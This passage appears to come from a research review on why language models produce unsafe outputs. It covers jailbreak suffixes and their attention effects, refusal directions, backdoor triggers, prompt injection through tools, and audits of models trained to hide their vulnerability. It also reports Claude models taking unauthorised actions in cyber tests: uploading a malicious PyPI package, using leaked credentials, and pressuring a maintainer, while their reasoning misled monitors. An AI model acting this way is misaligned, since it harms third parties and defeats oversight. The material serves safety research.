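The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gain could come from replies that merely fool that judge. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic sign of this in a random sample of replies. They also ran a different gradient-based attack in which one judge guided the search and another scored it. The new target still raised the success rate from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B and from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B. This is reassuring, though both judges came from the same benchmark and may make similar mistakes.

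*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives more reason for concern. On Llama-3.1-8B, one judge separated harmful from harmless replies with an AUROC of 0.64 when the attack was ordinary GCG, but only 0.48, no better than guessing, when a judge guided the attack. Human ratings of harm also stayed roughly flat as attacks progressed. But people rated only replies that another judge had flagged, so the search could still have made such replies more common.

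Early evaluations of GCG counted any reply as a success unless it contained a phrase from a list, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces. The list includes "I'm sorry", but also "illegal" and "Hello!". This rule counts meaningless text as a success and detailed instructions with a warning that the act is illegal as a failure. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded 93.3% of the time when scored by phrase matching and 62.6% when judged by GPT-4o.

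A judge's mistakes also affect when a search like PAIR stops. A false alarm ends the search before it has found anything harmful, while a missed success makes it continue. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often (88%) but wrongly flagged 16% of harmless replies. The researchers chose Llama Guard, which wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the jailbreaks. PAIR's reported success rates may therefore be too low, though by less than 47%, because a search that continues after a missed success may find another that the judge flags.

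### What successes and failures prove

If the judge is right, a success proves that a particular input can lead a particular model to an unsafe output, and the proof needs no theory of how the model works. It does not show how often the input would succeed if the model sampled many replies, how many other inputs would work, or whether a user would ever come across one. For example, a suffix of nonsense tokens that succeeds could be the only one among similar suffixes, or one of millions.

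A successful attack also does not identify the pathway that led to the unsafe output. The model may have failed to recognise the harm, recognised it without refusing, or started to refuse and then complied, and the attacker would see the same reply in each case.

A failed search proves much less than a successful one. It tests only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may stop at a suffix that no single replacement improves, even though a better one exists. It can also fail because its target phrase or judge doesn't suit the model. After many random samples on one prompt, the Clopper–Pearson interval can bound the chance of harm on that prompt. It can't show that the model is safe under attack, because an attack doesn't draw prompts at random and the claim of safety concerns the worst prompt, not the average one.

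Nasr and colleagues show how misleading failed searches can be. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence and scaling them up, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not just exploited the scoring. The original tests had used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose searches with little computing power. A more convincing test would give the attacker knowledge of the defence and a lot of computing power, though even then a failed search would not prove that no harmful input exists.

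Low success rates on larger models need the same caution. Tan and colleagues found that GCG's success rate fell from 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters to 39.9% on one with a billion and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, and they suggest that larger models are more robust. But the models came from three developers and differed in much more than size. The searches were also short. GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers, so an agreeing phrase may be a poor target for it. When the harmful requests were for code, GCG succeeded 12.3% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, so the choice of requests also affects how robust a model appears.

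### How suffixes capture attention

Successful attacks also give researchers examples to study with the methods from earlier sections. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimized for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. GCG had not optimized the suffixes to work across requests, so the researchers looked for the reason they did.

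They first blocked the chat markers just before the reply from attending to the suffix, and the jailbreaks then almost always failed. This is partly to be expected, because the model generates its first word at the last of these markers, where it could no longer attend to the suffix.

In a second, more informative test, Ben-Tov and colleagues started the reply with the agreeing phrase themselves, so the model didn't have to produce it. The model could still use the suffix directly when generating later words, but for most suffixes, blocking the route to the chat markers stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks. The suffixes must therefore do more at those markers than make the model begin by agreeing.

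Another experiment used 300 pairs of prompts that made the same request with different suffixes, one that jailbroke the model and one that didn't. Copying the attention outputs at the chat markers from the successful run into the failed one produced the jailbreak in most cases. In these experiments, the route from the suffix to the markers was necessary for the jailbreak and usually sufficient.

To measure how strongly the suffix affects the last marker, they split the attention output there into contributions from different parts of the prompt. The dominance of one part is

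dominance = ⟨contribution, total⟩ / ‖total‖²,

and the dominances of all parts add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix has a dominance of 12/16 = 0.75 and the request has 4/16 = 0.25.

In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as other suffixes, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the request contributed much less. This could explain how a suffix interrupts the refusal trajectory, because it largely displaces the request in the information that reaches the chat markers.

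More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 across 350 suffixes. A similar pattern appeared even among attempts the model refused. The correlation is moderate, so dominance can't fully explain universality. Dominance also measures only how much a suffix contributes, not what that contribution represents.

Interventions suggest that attention from the user's message to the chat markers helps attacks succeed. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of these attention links, and the success rate of a set of attacks fell from about 60% to 9% on Gemma-2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU scores fell by at most one percentage point. Rewarding this attention during the search produced suffixes that worked on more requests in all three models.

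### Transfer and the refusal direction

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which suffixes would work on requests other than the one they were made for. For each of four models, they generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 requests, then tested each suffix on the other 99. Some suffixes failed on their own request but succeeded on others.

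The main measure was how far a suffix moved the model's activation away from the refusal direction, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. They call this the suffix push:

push = (activation without suffix · r) − (activation with suffix · r),

where r is the refusal direction. If the product falls from 3 to 1 when the suffix is added, the push is 2. They also measured how strongly the request activated the direction by itself, and how far the suffix moved the activation at right angles to it.

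Larger pushes succeeded more often in every model. With the other measures at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and 37 in Llama 2. Push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own activation of the refusal direction predicted success better. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one was a weak predictor of success.

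In an analysis that included all the measures, more movement at right angles to the refusal direction was associated with higher attack success in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, but lower success in Vicuna and Llama 2. This measure combines every direction except refusal, so the same amount of movement could represent quite different changes in different models.

Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen2.5 more often than the reverse. Push predicted successful transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, but there were too few successes the other way to find any significant predictor.

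To test whether push helps attacks succeed, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues added a reward for it to GCG's search on Llama 3.2. The best setting raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, while stronger rewards lowered it below the original rate. This supports a modest causal role for push and shows that moving further along the direction doesn't always help. Attackers can optimise against internal measurements in general, so they can sometimes defeat monitors of internal states too.

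### Undoing one jailbreak with another

Jailbreaks that look very different, such as a nonsense suffix and a role-playing prompt, may affect the model in similar ways. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well enough, they averaged the change the jailbreak caused in the model's activations at the last token of the request. They then subtracted this average, the jailbreak vector, from the model's activations on successful jailbreaks of the same type and of other types.

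The table gives the share of these jailbreaks that still succeeded, averaged over the vectors tested. It also includes results for jailbreak vectors with their harmfulness component removed and for random vectors of the same length.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
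| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

Vectors from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the others. On both Vicuna models and Qwen, the vector from GCG stopped every jailbreak tested, including those written in ordinary language. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery conclude that different jailbreaks share a mechanism, and that lowering the model's internal signal of harmfulness is central to it.

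Much of this result has a simpler explanation. In every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one strengthened the harmfulness signal. Adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse even harmless questions, so strengthening the signal enough could stop a jailbreak regardless of how it worked. The steering also did some damage to general capabilities, lowering Qwen's MMLU score by 16 points.

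The vectors without the harmfulness component still stopped more jailbreaks than random vectors did, which is better evidence that the jailbreaks have something else in common. Removing that component made almost no difference in MPT, so what its jailbreaks share seems to have little to do with the harmfulness direction.

### Where the findings conflict

The two studies led by Ball reached different results on whether a larger change in the harm or refusal signal makes a jailbreak more successful. In the study of suffixes, push, which is how far a suffix shifts the signal away from refusal, was usually the best predictor of success. In the comparison of jailbreak types, the size of the drop in harmfulness had no clear relation to success. Asking for a poem caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. Telling the model to act as an evil confidant caused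 a much smaller drop on Qwen but succeeded 96% of the time.

The way each study chose its examples may explain this. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues compared successful and failed suffixes, all generated by GCG. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery measured the drop only on successful jailbreaks, then compared each type's average drop with its overall success rate. Without the failures, they could not test whether attempts with a larger drop succeed more often within a type. One study also used the refusal direction and the other a harmfulness direction, and these can behave differently under a jailbreak.

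The claim that jailbreaks share a mechanism is also in some tension with the finding that GCG suffixes capture attention unusually strongly. Both can be true if GCG weakens the harmfulness signal by drawing attention away from the request, while a role-playing prompt weakens it by changing how the model interprets the request. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that attention capture explains the shift away from harmfulness that other researchers have seen, but they leave the link to particular directions for future work. One could test this directly by reducing attention to the suffix and checking whether the harmfulness signal returns before the model starts its reply.

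## Unsafe behaviour that does not begin with a harmful request

A model can do harm even when its user has asked for nothing harmful. Its training may have gone wrong, its prompt may contain a hidden trigger, or a document it reads may contain an attacker's commands. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) may also take a harmful shortcut while doing an authorised task. The model may have no harmful request to recognise in these cases, so the refusal direction is not an obvious place to look for the cause.

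### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. If all the examples teach one bad habit, such as giving inaccurate health information, the model may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In earlier work, OpenAI researchers looked for its causes by ranking the features of a sparse autoencoder according to how much their activations changed after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the top features and had another model grade the replies. Steering is too slow to try on every feature, so this method misses any cause that ranks low.

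Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the features that change most may not cause the behaviour. For example, training on health information might strongly activate a feature for medical vocabulary, while a feature that barely changed causes the behaviour. The older method also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

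Their own ranking needs only the misbehaving model. They sample several replies to the same prompt and pair a misaligned reply with an aligned one. For each feature and each token of the prompt, they estimate how much the loss on a reply would rise if the feature returned to its average strength:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the slope of the loss. The loss is higher when the reply is less probable. The method averages δ over the prompt, subtracts the aligned reply's average from the misaligned reply's, and then averages the differences over many pairs of replies.

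Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average. If each unit lowers the misaligned reply's loss by 0.5 and raises the aligned reply's loss by 0.2, the feature scores 1.5 for the misaligned reply and −0.6 for the aligned one, a difference of 2.1. A feature 10 units above its average that affects neither reply scores zero, no matter how much fine-tuning changed it.

Both replies follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the slopes differ. The method therefore finds features that make one reply more likely when the model could give either, but it cannot find features that first become active while the model is writing. Because it is a first-order estimate, it can also be inaccurate, like attribution patching, when the effect of changing an activation is far from linear.

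Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the new ranking on two models. One had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of replies for the first model and 148 for the second. They took the top 100 features from each ranking, suppressed each feature in the misaligned model, and strengthened it in a separate model without the problem. In both cases, more of the new ranking's top features changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The steered models wrote new replies, so the experiment checked the estimates against actual behaviour.

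The same feature, which the researchers call "provocative", ranked first for both models. It responds to emotionally charged political writing. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. This is evidence that the feature can produce both behaviours, but strengthening it could also raise both scores by making any reply more extreme, even if the feature was not why either model misbehaved. The suppression experiments are better evidence of what the misaligned models relied on, and suppressing many of the top-ranked features also reduced the bad behaviour.

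### A trigger's path through the network

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in its input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) studies a harmless example. The developers of the 32-layer model Gaperon-8B trained it to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. A change of language is easy to measure, whereas planting a harmful trigger can damage a model's other behaviour.

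In the patching experiment, the researchers put the trigger after an English text, then replaced the trigger's nine tokens with random noise, which returned the model to English. They then restored the original activations one place at a time and measured how far the logits moved back towards French words.

Restoring the activation at the last token had little effect in the earliest layers, but the effect rose steeply around layers 4 and 5. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's tokens at that position. No single head contributed more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together contributed only 20% to 25%. The heads seem to assemble each word before combining the words. Scrambling the nine tokens broke the trigger, but five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed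 order worked 70% of the time.

Linear probes could tell ordinary French from English at every layer, but they classified the triggered text as English for most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26. Yet replacing the last token's activation at any of these layers stopped the switch to French. The trigger's signal became French words mainly in the final layer's MLP, which accounted for about 62% of the effect.

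The paper describes the signal as being at right angles to the model's direction for French. The evidence for this is weak because, as Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge, the direction for French is poorly defined from layer 16 to layer 29. There is stronger evidence that a classifier trained on ordinary French cannot detect a state that is about to produce French. A monitor trained on ordinary harmful text could fail in the same way if a trigger's signal does not resemble that text until the last layer.

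Kulumba and colleagues also conclude that the whole signal passes through one position. This is partly guaranteed in the last layers, because the model computes its next token from the last position, so overwriting the activation there replaces most of what determines the output. Corrupting the other eight trigger tokens from layer 28 onwards had almost no effect, which is a more informative result.

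Using noise to replace the trigger also affected the results. In six of ten checks, the noise made the model write repeated characters, fragments of code or other nonsense instead of English. When the researchers used common English words instead, the main findings held, but restoring the last token at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect rather than 1%. An experiment with noise alone would have placed the start of the pathway too late. The findings cover only one trigger in one model, as the results for a second trigger, for German, were too noisy to interpret. A backdoor that produces harmful text might work differently.

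### Instructions planted in tools and documents

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in something an agent will read, such as an email. "Delete the database" may be legitimate when it comes from the user, but it is an attack when it appears in an email the user wanted summarised. The model therefore has to track each command's source as well as its content.

Yu and colleagues tested when Qwen2.5-7B's activations distinguish instructions from data. They presented the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. A linear probe separated instructions from data with an AUROC of 0.924, even when they reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation did no better than chance. They then applied the direction that separates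 instructions from data to 192 runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents. At layers 4 and 8, the direction did not distinguish runs in which the agent obeyed the attacker from runs in which it resisted, but at layer 12 it did, with an AUROC of 0.817.

Yu and colleagues describe a gap between the layers where a command's role is readable and the later layers where editing it changes the model's action. In the test where the model chose between a weather tool and a calculator, copying the entire activation at the last token changed none of the 100 choices at layer 16 and all of them at layer 18.

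However, the gap may have little to do with roles. Copying the whole activation at layer 16 transfers everything the last token holds there, yet even this had no effect, probably because later attention layers read the original request again and replaced the copied information. If so, the jump between layers 16 and 18 marks where the choice of tool becomes fixed at the last token, which may not be where the model starts to treat a command as an instruction.

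The direction that changed tool choices was also a poor defence against real attacks. On AgentDojo tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, weakening it left the attack success rate near the original 34.6%. A direction computed from the difference between runs where the agent was hijacked and runs where it resisted, in the same workspace, lowered the rate to 21.2%. Directions worked poorly outside the setting they came from. One learned from tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but barely affected attacks through Slack or the agent's stored memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed direction gave no protection against attackers who adapted to it.

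In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) placed identical malicious text in either the user's message or material from a tool, and measured how often ten open models obeyed it across 98 cases. The same tools were available in both conditions. General-purpose models obeyed the text 35.8 percentage points less often when it came through a tool. The difference was only 11.6 points for models that developers advertise for use as agents.

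| Where the attack was | Agent models obeyed | General-purpose models obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| In a tool's description | 53.3% | 46.0% |
| In a tool's output | 6.7% | 16.7% |

Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat a tool's description as instructions and its output as data. Their comparison of the two is less controlled than the one with user messages, because the 50 description attacks and the 24 output attacks had different designs. Some of the difference could come from how persuasive the attacks were.

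An experiment to look for a mechanism ran Llama-3.3-70B on the 50 description attacks and on harmless versions of similar length, then copied the last token's activation between the two runs. The model's first output token was the same for both versions in 44 cases, so copying could visibly switch it in only six. At layers 48 and 64 of 80, copying from the harmless run restored the harmless token in all six, and copying from the attacked run produced the attack's token in five.

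Six out of six is a small sample, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 54% to 100%. Over all 50 cases, the patches shifted the next-token probabilities in the expected direction by a small but statistically significant amount. The experiment did not include attacks in tool outputs, so it cannot explain why models followed those less often.

The paper also concludes that the signal has a nonlinear form that linear probes miss. Patching cannot establish this, because it copies the whole activation however the information is stored. The probes also told attacks from harmless text with 87% to 99% accuracy within each channel, but failed when trained on user messages and tested on tool descriptions, or the reverse. A simpler explanation is that each channel has its own linear direction, which would also fit the poor transfer that Yu and colleagues found.

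### Evidence from inside current frontier models

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to hack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so refusing would have been the wrong response. They were also told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

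In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. During the run, its written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic used two tools to check whether the model's activations agreed with this reasoning. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph of description. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how much an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. These were the main results for Mythos 5:

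- The T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.
- The reasoning for 234 actions called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that it was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt.
- When researchers interrupted the run to ask questions, 103 of 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless (4%) repeatedly produced descriptions of the model rationalising.

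A second model, used only for research inside Anthropic, often said it would stop if its target were real, but then carried on. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, but showed no reliable sign of it in answers where the model did stop. A consistent signal also appeared at one point in the original run, after the model had established that its internet access was real. There was no internal sign of concealed doubt in the rest of its reasoning.

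Anthropic calls this evidence weak, and the autoencoder's descriptions can include things that are not in the activation. Even an accurate description such as "building a justification for continuing" might only summarise what the model was writing. Unlike the T-lens result, the 19% figure has no comparison rate, so it is hard to know how often the same signal would appear by chance. Both tools only read activations, so neither can show that an unspoken doubt, if there was one, affected what the model did.

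Stronger causal evidence came from editing the transcript and letting the model continue from there. This method treats the transcript as part of the pathway, much as resampling treats a chain of thought. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but did not make the model act less often. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, responded to different information.

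| Model | What researchers added to the transcript | How often the model still acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system, such as security certificates | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
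| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

For Opus 4.7, "acted" also counts cases where the model only read public pages or user data and changed nothing, and these made up most of the remaining 23%. Evidence about authorisation changed the model's behaviour a great deal, but further evidence that the target was real changed it little, because the model already described the target as real. Even a perfect internal monitor for whether the target is real would therefore have been of little use on Opus 4.7.

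When Anthropic showed each piece of tool output from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, the copy judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled the evidence that way for only 1% of actions. The model could therefore often recognise signs of a real system, but something in the accumulated context changed how it interpreted them, and the internal tools did not identify what.

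Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with the same model, Mythos 5, in July 2026. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

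Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where its answer to a direct question was that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. The model's answers and its decisions to act may therefore depend on different internal states, much as a probe can read a direction that the model does not use. This evidence is behavioural, so it does not show what those states are.

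In a simulated version of the hacking task, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic's newer models did so less often, but still in 31% of runs for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. They did so only after stating that the environment was fake. Because they were right, it is hard to predict how they would act on a real network.

### When harm unfolds over many actions

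Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the PyPI incident. Each action and its result became input for later ones, so the pathway ran through a long written history as well as through the network's layers. An intervention can work at one step and fade a few steps later. Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and recorded how often Mythos 5 stopped:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Runs that stopped |
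|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic attributes the decline to momentum, a model's tendency to continue a course of action because it has already begun it. Task length also matters for edits to activations. When Yu and colleagues edited a single position at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded in 25% of one-step runs but 84% of runs with three or more steps. Editing the whole tool output reduced the overall attack success rate at that layer from 54% to 32%. Both results suggest that testing an intervention on a short run, or one step before the harm, can overestimate how well it works in a long run.

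The history can also change abruptly when a transcript grows too long and software condenses it into a summary. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero after the first summary, then rose to about 40% after the second. A summary may therefore remove or restore information that affects the model's later statements, and an analysis of a single prompt would miss this.

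Small probabilities add up over a long run. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each of 1,881 actions, and the chances were independent, it would do so at least once about 85% of the time. The chance of backing off can add up in the same way. When Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where it had originally recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Over ten independent stretches of that length, it would have a 43% chance of backing off. But if the same context keeps producing the same decision, the model could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

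Many of the individual actions also look innocent. Registering an email account is harmless unless it is a step towards publishing malicious software, and attacking a server is acceptable if the server is part of the exercise. A monitor has to infer the plan and the circumstances, and the model's reasoning can mislead it about both. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, in which the model insisted that everything was simulated, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when it could not read the reasoning. But hiding the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

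## What happens when the methods are tested on the same models

Most of the studies described so far tested one method on models and prompts the researchers chose, so it is hard to say which method works best. A few studies have run several methods on the same models. In most of these, the researchers plant a known flaw in a model through extra training so they can check what each method finds.

### Models that refuse until someone pushes them

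In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could look safe in every static audit and still be close to complying with harmful requests. A static audit observes a model's outputs or activations without changing the model or optimising against it. They call the difference between the safety such audits certify and the vulnerability an intervention reveals the "audit gap". To show that the gap can exist, they trained "dissociated models" from three small chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B.

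For each one, they first trained a harmful version that answers harmful requests. They then averaged the activations of the harmful and original versions at the middle layer, at the last token of harmful prompts. The direction from the original's average to the harmful version's, scaled to length 1, is d. Their "nudge" adds a small amount of d at every position:

h → h + 0.06 ρ d,

where ρ is the average length of the original model's activations at that layer. If that length is 100, the nudge has length 6.

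Training rewarded the dissociated model for refusing harmful requests in normal use, for complying with them when the nudge was present, and for keeping its token probabilities close to the original model's. It also moved the model's activation at the last prompt token closer to the harmful version's.

The researchers then ran two static audits. In the first, they compared the models' replies. The dissociated models refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals and answered harmless questions about equally well. On 15 requests wrapped in simple jailbreak templates, the number of harmful replies fell from one to zero for Gemma, but rose from zero to five for Llama and from three to four for Qwen. Jiang and colleagues treat these differences as chance because they point in different directions and even the largest is not statistically significant. In the second audit, they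 used a probe trained on each original model to tell refusals from compliant answers. Its AUROC was almost exactly 1 on both the original and the dissociated models.

Interventions gave a very different picture. Each cell shows the original model's result, then the dissociated model's:

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests, no intervention | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
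| Optimised push, same size as the nudge | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Random push, same size | 1% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 12% → 7% |
| Steering along the harmful direction | 0% → 96% | 8% → 83% | 17% → 88% |
| Patching the model's activations into the original | 0% → 17% | 2% → 55% | 13% → 43% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning until 80% comply | 10 → 5 | 16.7 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

The percentages are the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply, according to the HarmBench classifier. The researchers found the optimised push using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a push to make an agreeing phrase more likely and shrinks it whenever it exceeds a size limit. They set that limit to the nudge's size but did not use the nudge's direction in the search. Random pushes of the same size rarely worked, so the vulnerability depends on the push's direction as well as its size.

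Steering is weaker evidence because it uses the direction the models learned to respond to, so its success mainly confirms that the training worked. The fine-tuning result is more independent. When the researchers fine-tuned on harmful data from a source not used to build the models, the dissociated versions still reached 80% compliance sooner than the originals. But the dissociated Gemma took about 13 steps, up from 5, compared with 20 for the original Gemma.

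The patching result is the most informative about pathways. The dissociated model refuses, yet copying its middle-layer activations into the original model often makes the original comply. Whether an activation at one layer is a predecessor to harmful output therefore depends on the later layers that process it.

The original Qwen model also complied with 48% of requests under the optimised push, compared with 12% under a random one. An untampered model can therefore have a sizeable gap between the two rates.

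Jiang and colleagues also ran GCG, the suffix search, on the two Llama models. This tests whether text alone can reach the planted weakness. GCG succeeded on 13 of 25 requests (52%) against the dissociated model and 4 of 25 (16%) against the original. Among the runs that reached the agreeing phrase, the median was 21 steps for the dissociated model and 166 for the original.

### A score for how easily safety gives way

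The Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) compares the safety a model loses with the size of the push that caused the loss. For a prompt x, it is

LVS(x) = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001),

where y is the normal reply, y′ is the reply after a push δ, and S is a harmlessness score from a separate model. Suppose a push lowers the harmlessness score from 2.0 to 0.5. If the push has length 9, the LVS is 1.5 / log 10, or about 0.65. If it has length 99, the LVS is 1.5 / log 100, or about 0.33. An elevenfold increase in length only halves the score, because the logarithm is there to keep a few very long pushes from dominating.

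At the nudge layer, the median LVS was 0.56 for the dissociated Gemma and 0.22 for the original. The medians were 0.71 and 0.23 for Llama, and 0.22 and 0.08 for Qwen. The evidence is weaker for Qwen because the 95% interval for the prompt-by-prompt difference between the two models included zero.

An openly harmful model scores close to zero because it has no safety left to lose, so a low score does not show that a model is safe. The length of the push also depends on the length of the prompt and the usual size of the model's activations, so comparing scores between architectures means little. The dissociated Llama scored 25.4 at the first layer, where the model looks up its token vectors. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to an artefact unrelated to the planted weakness, so the layer with the highest score is not necessarily where the weakness lies.

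### Five released models

Jiang and colleagues tested five public models on 60 harmful requests to see whether such gaps occur outside the setup they had constructed. Four of the models had safety training, including a version of Llama 3 8B hardened with circuit breakers. The fifth, Dolphin, is a version of Llama 3 8B that answers most harmful requests. The other models had no harmful version that could be used to define a direction, so the researchers steered each model along its own refusal direction, towards its average activation on harmless prompts.

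| Model | No push | Optimised push | Random push | Steering | Random steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Only Qwen2.5 7B showed a statistically significant effect. It complied with 16 requests under steering and eight under a random push of the same size. Its compliance under steering was far below the 83% to 96% seen in the dissociated models. The survey suggests that gaps as large as the planted ones are not universal, but four safety-trained models are too few to show how rare they are. It also covers only small pushes at one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues made every chat model they studied comply by removing the refusal direction entirely.

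### The argument that an audit must intervene

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a safety audit has to intervene on the model, not only observe it. They start from the premise, true by definition, that a static audit measures the model's behavior or activations on the prompts the auditor tries.

They then need two models that agree on these measurements but differ in how easily they can be pushed into unsafe outputs. The dissociated models meet this need for the two audits that were run, but not for every possible static audit. The probe classified activations averaged over the tokens of a response, so it may have detected little more than whether the response was a refusal. It was not applied to the last token of the prompt. At that token, in the nudge layer, the dissociated models' activations had moved 98% to 99% of the way from the original model's average to the harmful version's.

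Jiang and colleagues reply that an auditor could not measure this without a harmful version of the model, which only fine-tuning can produce. But an auditor with both the original and the dissociated model could compare their activations at that token and see a large change, even without knowing what it meant. This comparison is impossible with the dissociated model alone.

The argument also requires that interventions reveal what static audits miss. The evidence for this is strong, since five different interventions separated the models. But passing these tests does not show that a model is safe. The researchers searched for pushes within a fixed limit and mostly at known layers, and someone could train a model to produce unsafe outputs only under a different kind of change. An audit also does not always have to change the model's internals, because GCG changed only the input and still separated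 the two Llama models.

The remaining premise is that auditors should care how a model responds to changes in its activations. Whether this is true depends on who could make those changes.

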